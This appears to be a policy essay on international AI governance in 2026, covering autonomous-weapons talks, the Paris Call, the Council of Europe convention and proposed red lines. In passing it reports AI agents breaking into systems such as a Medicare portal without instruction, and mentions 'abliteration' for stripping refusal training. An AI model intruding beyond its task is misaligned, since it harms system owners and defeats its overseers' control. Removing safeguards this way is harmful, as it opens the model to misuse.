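The weakness is that buyers of AI may need the sellers more than the sellers need them. A country that refused foreign CFCs could buy a slightly more expensive coolant, but a country that refuses the best AI models may fall behind in medicine, software and defence against hackers. The June 2026 directive showed that Washington is prepared to withhold models itself. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen complained in December that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies, according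 to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). A European threat to shut out American models would be more convincing if Europe had good models of its own.

Buyers control some things that developers need. Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out in *Foreign Affairs* that the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Germany makes optical equipment and South Korea makes memory. He proposes a standards body whose members could refuse to sell such inputs to badly regulated countries, and refuse to import AI from companies whose supply chains run through those countries. The body would check each country's laws and leave inspecting companies to national regulators.

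Trager's model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The task force lists countries with weak rules against money laundering, and banks then avoid those countries. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Trager thinks governments could set up an AI version within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

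He may be too hopeful about that. Banks obey the Task Force's lists largely because they fear enormous fines and losing the ability to clear payments in dollars, and both threats depend heavily on the United States. Without American support, an AI blacklist would have to rely on withholding Dutch machines and Korean memory, which would immediately hurt the companies that sell them and could lead Washington to retaliate. The plan looks more workable as a way to stop developers from moving to lightly regulated countries, an aim Washington might share.

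Trade law is a smaller obstacle than it seems. No government has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions at the WTO. Members of an AI group could avoid Europe's mistakes over genetically modified crops by applying the same published tests to their own models as to those of non-members.

### Paying for compliance

The ozone fund worked because it paid for a specific result. Its money helped persuade China and India not to become huge producers of CFCs. Most countries that import AI will not build frontier models, so a fund would have less reason to pay them for restraint. It could instead pay for the work an AI treaty would require of them, such as testing imported models in local languages and keeping an office open at night to receive warnings. The capacity fund that Guterres has proposed could do this if its grants required such work. Without that requirement, the grants would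 be worthwhile development aid but would give countries no reason to join a treaty.

Promises of access can easily achieve little. The UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026 to widen access to AI. It is modelled on a broadband commission set up in 2010, but Stokel-Walker notes that 2.2 billion people are still offline.

Shared compute would be a stronger incentive, because many governments want it and cannot afford it. A group of states could build a data centre and give computing time to any member that kept the rules. Researchers in Kenya or Jamaica could train medical or language models there, and a state that stopped reporting incidents would lose its access. The centre would hold no old military secrets, so its founders could let every member inspect it from the first day, much as the Antarctic parties did with their stations.

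Sharing computing time would also be expensive. The ozone fund has spent a little over $4 billion in more than thirty years, and a single large AI data centre can cost several times that. Most of the chips would have to come from American companies, and the US government could block the sale. The ozone fund reduced damage by converting refrigerator factories to new coolants, but a shared data centre could add to the danger by giving more people the means to build powerful AI. Its managers would therefore have to check what each member was training.

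## The talks on autonomous weapons

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets since 2014, longer than any other UN attempt to write rules for a single use of AI. They cannot outvote a government that objects, as the parties to the ozone treaty can when they tighten limits. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years.

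A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. A remotely piloted drone does not count. According to Anews, the person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit or when. A state that sends one across a border intends to do damage, some of which the law of war permits, so governments argue mainly about mistakes and about how much control a person must keep.

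### From human rights to arms control

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that Heyns's report led to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the following year. The move to the convention narrowed the subject to armed conflict, whereas human rights law also covers the police, who might one day use such weapons on crowds.

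The convention is a short framework treaty from 1980. Its separate protocols each cover a kind of weapon, such as incendiary bombs or booby traps, or the remains of weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a new protocol.

Consensus has not always been fatal. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But no major power depended on blinding lasers. The parties last restricted a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. (A protocol of 2003 is about clearing up unexploded munitions.)

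The parties set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can take part. By 2018 a clear majority of participants wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018).

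The 2021 review conference ended in much the same way. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel, and reported that the conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The experts could therefore draft the content of possible rules but not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

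### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Most supporters of new rules want to ban the worst autonomous weapons and restrict the others, but they disagree about which weapons to ban.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants to ban any weapon whose effects its users cannot predict and limit well enough, and any autonomous weapon that targets people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because the machine would have to recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

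The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons, but armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out targeting a bus, for example, which is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may later carry commuters, and the weapon may not detect the difference. Armies would also have to test the weapons in realistic conditions and keep them under human judgement and control.

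France and Germany also favour two parts, but their ban would cover only weapons that are entirely outside human control, according to the German foreign ministry in *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a report by the German news site heise reposted on HeadTopics. This ban is much narrower, and states would give up very little by accepting it because few commanders want a weapon that nobody can control. For example, the ICRC would prohibit a drone sent to hunt soldiers in a marked area for one hour, while France and Germany would probably regulate it.

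In July 2026 the expert group had a draft that banned the use of weapons with unpredictable effects but did not ban targeting people. The ICRC still thought it was good enough to start negotiations. On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or the design and development of the weapons.

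Leaving design out of any rule about AI seriously weakens the rule, because much of a system's behavior depends on how it was trained and tested. An officer in the field can do little about a target-recognition model that confuses ambulances with troop carriers.

### The November conference

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November, several hours late. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Krone's *Großmächte torpedieren Regeln für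 Killerroboter* counts 98 of the 128 parties as ready to negotiate a binding treaty.

They did not get that mandate. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing "by consensus" an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The parties will then decide, again by consensus. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

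Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that a binding treaty is still possible, and Thöni called the result a significant achievement. Their view is reasonable, because the 2023 mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for an instrument itself. But any party that objected this year can object again in 2028.

Procedural disputes took up much of the week. Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless the conference restricted the speaking rights of the EU and other observers, according to taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter*. This blocked most formal sessions, so delegations had to work informally. The conference did not carry out its regular review of the existing protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because the negotiations had excluded several countries that are not members of the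 convention.

### Who blocked a treaty, and why

Accounts differ on who was most responsible for the collapse of the talks. According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Russia filibustered from the first day while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. The heise report lists the United States with Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules in principle, and adds that Washington wanted to give the next stage five years. Two EU diplomats cited by Notizie.it (2026) said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that some countries were "hiding behind Russia".

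These accounts are mostly compatible. Russia did the most to obstruct the conference, but even without Russia, the American objection would have prevented a binding mandate.

Reports differ on the positions of France and Germany. The Guardian lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding text. Notizie.it reports that France proposed a mix of binding and non-binding parts. Germany told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but might support an alternative that could win consensus, and taz reports that German delegates made this clear during the conference.

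China supported a new protocol, or was at least willing to accept one. Its support may commit it to less than it seems to, because Human Rights Watch listed China in 2021 as favouring a ban on use only, which would let it keep developing and producing autonomous weapons.

Krone reports that the United States gave two reasons in a working paper. One is that governments can adapt non-binding rules more quickly as technology and warfare change. That is true of this convention, where changing a protocol requires everyone to agree again. It is less true of treaties in general, because some, such as the ozone treaty, have adjustable limits.

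The United States also argues, as does Russia, that the existing law of war is sufficient. That law already applies to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon it uses. But the law does not specify how reliable a target-recognition system must be, or how long a weapon may search for targets unattended. The July draft began to supply such detail, and the United States and Russia helped to remove it, which makes their confidence in the existing law less credible.

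Diplomats cited in HeadTopics' *UN-Verhandlungen über autonome Waffen* think Washington and Moscow also want to make full use of their technological advantages in current conflicts, such as those with Iran and in Ukraine. A government at war or expecting war will be reluctant to give up a weapon that its enemy might keep.

### What consensus did to the text

Because decisions required consensus, an opponent of a treaty could let the conference fail and lose nothing, so most of the pressure to compromise fell on the states that wanted one. In the final hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands because, as a Brazilian diplomat told Notizie.it, they feared leaving with nothing.

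Delay also helped the opponents. When Heyns wrote his report, these weapons were mostly a prospect. By 2026 campaigners said that armies had used them in several conflicts, and arms companies had a market to protect. The bans on blinding lasers and Antarctic mining came before anyone depended on what they prohibited. Each further year of discussion probably makes agreement on autonomous weapons harder.

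Still, the expert group's September text has some value because Russia and the United States accepted it, so other governments can quote its wording on human control back to them. A majority vote would have produced stronger wording, but both countries could have dismissed it as the view of other states.

The UN's permanent forum on cyber security also works by consensus, so one government could delay rules for AI agents there too.

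### The vote in New York

In October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The resolution called for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. Every UN member sits on the committee, and no state has a veto.

Support for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons has stayed high since 2023, while the resolutions have asked for more. The full Assembly passed the first in 2023 with 152 votes. A second got 166 votes in 2024, but it only arranged informal consultations because the United States and a few others opposed a mandate to negotiate, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and asked the expert group to finish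 its work "with a view to future negotiations".

The resolution that 163 states voted for is a recommendation, so their votes do not commit them to signing a treaty. A government can also vote for "an instrument" while hoping for a non-binding one. About 100 countries argued for binding rules in Geneva, though the two figures are not directly comparable because many UN members do not belong to the weapons convention.

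The Assembly could also adopt a treaty itself. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The treaty entered into force the next year. The vote could not oblige any state to join. Russia never joined and the United States signed but did not ratify, though China joined in 2020.

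### Leaving the forum, as with mines

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the UN. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines, after the weapons convention's 1996 rules restricted mines without banning them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. A similar process led to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

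The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the mine ban, but more than 160 other states did. Those states destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in mines almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, though clearance and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991.

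Georgia Hinds, a legal expert at the ICRC, told heise that it is wrong to insist on every state's support before negotiations start. She argues that disarmament treaties create a stigma that extends beyond their members and influence exports and industry. The record on mines partly supports her argument.

That influence has been weakest in the war in Ukraine. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale since 2022, and the United States agreed in 2024 to supply some to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions these withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the Geneva talks.

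A ban on autonomous weapons would face that kind of strain from the start. In 1997 many generals could accept losing mines, which were old, cheap and often dangerous to their own troops. Autonomous drones are new, and armies expect a great deal from them. Compliance would also be harder to check. A deminer can dig up a mine and identify it, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

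The comparison with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is closest for weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed ban covers those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is nearly the same wording the treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. Mines are about the simplest autonomous weapons, and more than 160 states have at some point accepted that a device should not kill whoever comes near it. A treaty limited to weapons that target people might therefore attract many of those states. It would still not regulate Russian or American drones unless those countries joined.

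### Promises between presidents

Meanwhile, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification. It also did not rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack or advise a president, where a false alarm could influence the human decision.

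In 2025 the General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. The vote suggests that nuclear powers prefer to make such promises in their own words, though these four may have objected to other parts of the text.

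Delegates in Geneva were still arguing when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported afterwards that there was a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to Rediff (2026), he told CNBC that the promise also included not making AI autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, and no joint text resolves the difference between the two accounts.

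In Geneva the United States mentioned the presidents' discussion of human control but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. These positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because Bessent's version of human control would require little. A commander who switches on a weapon in the morning is arguably "involved" in everything it does that day. If only major actions need a human decision, a drone could select and kill a single soldier without one.

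## The UN, French, British and European efforts to agree rules for civilian AI

The weapons talks cover AI only in armed conflict, but the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was a civilian product doing a civilian task. By December 2026 governments were trying to make rules for civilian AI through the Council of Europe, the UN, a summit in Barbados, a French-led declaration and Britain's plans for the G20. Only the Council of Europe has produced a treaty so far, and none of the five efforts gives a country that has been harmed by another country's AI systems a legal claim against it.

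### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It negotiated its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day. In its first year it received more than a dozen signatures but no ratifications. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

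Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have a system for identifying and reducing risks, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. People whose rights an AI system has violated should have a remedy. The parties report their progress to a joint conference, which can discuss a government's failings but cannot punish them.

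These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it chose. The United States wanted this choice, while the EU wanted the same duties for everyone. A government that prefers voluntary guidelines for its AI developers can therefore join and argue that the guidelines are appropriate measures.

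A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It would therefore do little to restrain an intelligence service that hacks a foreign ministry with an AI agent. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's evaluation with live internet access, which led to the Medicare break-in, might well count as such testing and so not be exempt.

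The convention does little for victims abroad. It sets out a government's duties to people, and human rights law mostly limits those duties to people within that government's jurisdiction. The convention probably doesn't cover a Barbadian bank that loses money to an AI agent running in Europe. Its most useful provision for other countries is a duty to exchange information, "as appropriate", about serious effects of AI on human rights, including risks found in research or in private companies. This is the beginning of a duty to warn, but it has no deadline and lets each government decide what is appropriate.

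States that did not take part in the negotiations, including Barbados, also need an invitation to join, and every existing party has to agree to it.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

All UN members can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that also includes companies and researchers. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel reports once a year on non-military AI and may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

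The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where governments considered the panel's first report. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can oblige a government to do anything, and neither hears complaints about harm. For countries that had never joined a discussion on AI, taking part was probably the main gain.

The panel's reports could still matter in a legal dispute if they came to carry as much weight as the climate science behind the International Court of Justice's stringent standard of care, but they are far from that now. Governments do not approve the AI panel's findings line by line, so the experts can write faster and more frankly, but governments can more easily disown their conclusions.

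The panel could achieve a more modest result by documenting how often AI agents break into systems without being instructed to. A government that had received the panel's report could not easily claim that it had been unable to foresee such a break-in.

### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested they first agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He did not ask for a treaty, and WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks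 outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he did not assume one model would suit every country.

Guterres's proposal deals with cross-border harm mainly through sharing information. He wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Including near misses is valuable because they would cover incidents like the British test. His suggested starting points did not include compensation, although his host, Mia Mottley, wanted AI laboratories to pay for the damage their agents do.

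The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have access to a basic level of computing power.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica notes, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

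### What the Paris Call commits anyone to

The Paris Call came out of a mostly virtual meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. It is a political declaration that both governments and companies signed. It deals more directly than the other efforts with who is responsible for damage abroad.

Press reports overstated that part. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) says policymakers committed themselves to clarifying responsibility for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. In the full text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they only "recognize the need to ensure that legal frameworks clarify responsibilities and accountability" for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders".

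The difference in wording is probably deliberate, because the drafters used the stronger verb elsewhere in the declaration. Policymakers "commit" to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers "commit" to disclosing what their models can do.

The sentence is also limited to large-scale damage, so damage to a single bank would probably not qualify. It does not specify whether national laws or a treaty should clarify responsibility, and a law could do so by saying that the developer has none. Its two purposes, protecting the people affected and giving AI companies legal certainty, can conflict. For example, a low cap on damages would give companies certainty but could leave victims without full compensation.

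Still, the governments that signed have accepted in writing that current law is unclear when harm crosses a border. Barbados could quote this to any signatory that resists talks on liability.

The developers' promises are more definite. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This is close to Mottley's off switch, except that the developer decides when to use it. The commitment also doesn't cover copies of open-weight models, because the developer does not control them. For those copies, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will strip out safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which removes a model's trained tendency to refuse requests.

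Developers also agree to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets a few chosen testers examine its systems may not have to change anything. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires little in a country that has no such standards.

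The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning. They see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones, including between governments. But they promise only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. The Call would have given Australia no firmer right to hear about the Medicare break-in.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies accepted no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair, but a company's public promise can have legal effects under national law. In some countries, regulators can act against a company that misleads its customers about its safety practices, and a court may treat the promise as evidence of what a careful developer does.

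### Who signed

Official lists of the signatories contradict each other. The Dutch government names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

The Canadian list is almost certainly right for the day of the meeting. Japan's government declined to join, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The nine countries on the Dutch list are also exactly those whose leaders took part, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, so someone in the Dutch government probably copied the wrong list. The British Prime Minister's Office's account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention a British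 signature.

The Canadian and Dutch company lists both include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Canada's list also includes a tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

The Call stayed open, so the support Macron claimed two weeks later, from 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, does not conflict with the earlier figures.

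The published versions of the text differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas where participants agreed on the need for quick results, but the Canadian version does not. Canada first posted its version about an hour before the French presidency did, so it may be an earlier draft. The difference matters little, because none of the commitments sets up any verification.

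The absences matter more than the miscounting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The EU, which has the most developed AI law of any of them, is not on the attendance list.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

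Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. Guterres's deadline happens to fall in the same week.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's four "guardrails" for AI. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and Burnham has offered other countries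 the institute's expertise.

None of the guardrails mentions harm to other states. The closest is the one on reporting, which covers what developers tell "governments and the public", but a foreign government might find out only when the public does. Britain could fix this by adding that a government that receives a report must pass it on to any country affected.

Nobody outside a small circle seems to know what legal form the Compact would take, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's summary of Politico's reporting. One person familiar with the discussions spoke of building something like a coalition of the willing. Burnham is likely to begin with private talks and avoid any big move in Miami, where President Trump is hosting.

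Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. In September he recalled how small working groups had drawn up principles for each country to carry out, and he presented Britain as an "honest broker", according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Through that method, the G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 without a treaty, and most members later adopted stricter capital rules for banks. But the crisis had already cost their taxpayers enormous sums, and the United States wanted the rules. AI has not yet done comparable damage, and Washington's attitude to AI rules is very different.

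The G20's own record on AI is thin, though its members endorsed non-binding principles in 2019. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their discussions of AI governance. He takes this as evidence of real cooperation, but it may only show that diplomats who need everyone's agreement leave out whatever they disagree about.

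The United States stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, and Argentina quit the negotiations just before envoys were due to adopt the draft declaration (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*). The remaining members adopted it anyway. The declaration calls for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Burnham could also go ahead without the United States in Manchester, but the resulting safety compact would then leave out most of the AI systems it is meant to cover.

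Burnham says the world cannot wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain has changed its position quickly. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, saying the statement lacked practical clarity and ignored national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. In September 2026 it had still not signed a Finnish-led call for human control of AI and mandatory steps before release, according to Wingate's (2026) *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

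### Washington and Beijing

The American government rejects international control over AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In November 2026 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

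Part of this is fear of losing to China. A rule that American companies obey and Chinese companies evade would leave the United States worse off. American officials also have reason to worry about who would write the rules and who would check compliance. In a UN body, governments that censor their citizens would vote on what counts as a safe answer from a chatbot. Foreign inspectors might also learn how the best models work.

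These objections are reasonable against a powerful world regulator, which hardly anyone in Paris or Bridgetown proposed, but they are much weaker against a duty to warn a country after an agent has broken into its computers. The United States seems to see the difference, since it has agreed to explore warnings with China. It also accepts promises from companies. In September 2026, Trump brought together AI executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The United States would probably accept voluntary standards for testing, especially ones its own institute had helped to write, but it would be far harder to persuade it to accept inspections or liability to foreign states.

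China says it wants the UN to lead. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It would promote shared standards and help poorer countries use AI.

China mainly fears exclusion. American export controls already limit its access to advanced chips, and a club of rich democracies could use its safety standards to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets. At the UN, China can count on support from many developing countries, and it can offer them free open-weight models.

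Supporting UN rules also commits China to little while nobody is drafting any. China has called for global testing of large models, but testers would need access to unreleased models and training records to find the worst problems, and China has not said that it would grant this. It also insists on each country's sovereignty over its own AI, which suits a government that does not want foreigners inspecting its laboratories. Li's proposal does not cover compensation for harm abroad. China would probably accept a UN framework with common tests and shared technology but no inspectors.

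Many governments do not want to choose between the two. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Paris meeting that loss of control over AI was a cross-border security problem, but her government did not join the declaration. Its chief cabinet secretary said Japan should not prejudge any approach at this stage. Japan prefers to build on the Hiroshima process, a set of voluntary principles for AI developers that it launched through the G7 in 2023, and would cooperate on assessing risks and sharing information.

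### Access, and the fear of being shut out

States that import AI may see safety rules as a new way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves. Mottley told the Bridgetown summit that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. At the 2025 G20 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact that would include human oversight and a ban on using AI for crime and terrorism. He also complained that technology was concentrating opportunities in a few hands and asked for open-source models instead of exclusive ones, according to Mohan.

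In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to take its newest models offline, which made this fear more concrete by showing that even a close ally could lose access overnight. According to SecurityWeek, Macron made what he called a forceful plea to Trump not to keep the most advanced AI for the United States, and warned that American firms would lose value if they could switch off access like a light. He also promised more money for French AI companies in case cooperation broke down.

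Two things importers want may conflict. Mottley asks for both access to foreign models and an off switch that might discourage developers from selling to Barbados.

Most of these governments would probably accept safety rules in return for computing time, training for their own testers, or a promise that exporters would not withdraw a model without notice. They would have good reason to refuse rules that restricted open-weight models without offering a substitute, because these are the only frontier technology many of them can run themselves. This is a serious obstacle to any strict agreement, since nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released.

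### Red lines

Some campaigners think all these efforts are too weak for the danger. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, support the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which was launched at the UN in September 2025. They want governments to agree on a short list of things that AI systems must never do or that people must never do with them. The campaign's suggestions include bans on releasing AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure and on building systems that copy themselves without permission.

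Both examples are cross-border harms, so red lines have an advantage over general principles. A ban on releasing self-copying agents would protect Barbados wherever the developer was based. Poorer countries would also find it easier to accept than a cap on training, because no hospital or school needs an agent that copies itself.

The campaigners fear that a system will escape human control before governments finish discussing frameworks. They would accept leaving most of AI to national law if the few prohibitions were clear and governments enforced them. The French version of the campaign, *red lines*, calls for a political agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. That deadline is less than four weeks away, and no such agreement is in sight.

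The ban would be hard to enforce. Developers rarely set out to build an agent that hacks banks, so a ban on intentional conduct alone would not apply to the accidents that have happened. If the ban covers any agent that ever breaks into a system, every frontier developer may already have violated it. The ban would need to specify what testing a developer must do before release and what failure rate is too high. This would require technical standards, even though the point of the red lines was to act without waiting for them.

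### A convention, a declaration or a club

Governments that want to turn these efforts into something firmer have three main options, and each would treat a country like Barbados differently.

States could write a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and lets the parties add protocols later. An AI convention could begin with a common definition of an incident, contact points and a duty to warn, which the Paris signatories have partly accepted. A protocol on compensation could follow. All states could join, and those that did would be legally bound.

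Agreeing on a framework first and adding protocols later can be slow, and the outcome is uncertain. The ozone negotiators went from a framework to binding limits in two years, but the parties to the tobacco convention of 2003 took nine years to agree on their first protocol, against smuggling, and another six to bring it into force. States can also join the framework and never ratify the protocol, so Barbados might take part in conferences for a decade without any right to payment. If the parties had to decide by consensus, one government could block any protocol, as in the weapons talks.

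A new UN convention would be a better framework than the Council of Europe's existing convention, though it would take longer to negotiate. The Council of Europe's convention could serve, and several AI-producing states have already signed it. But its subject is human rights, its exemptions for national security and defence would leave out attacks by governments, and most of the world had no part in writing it.

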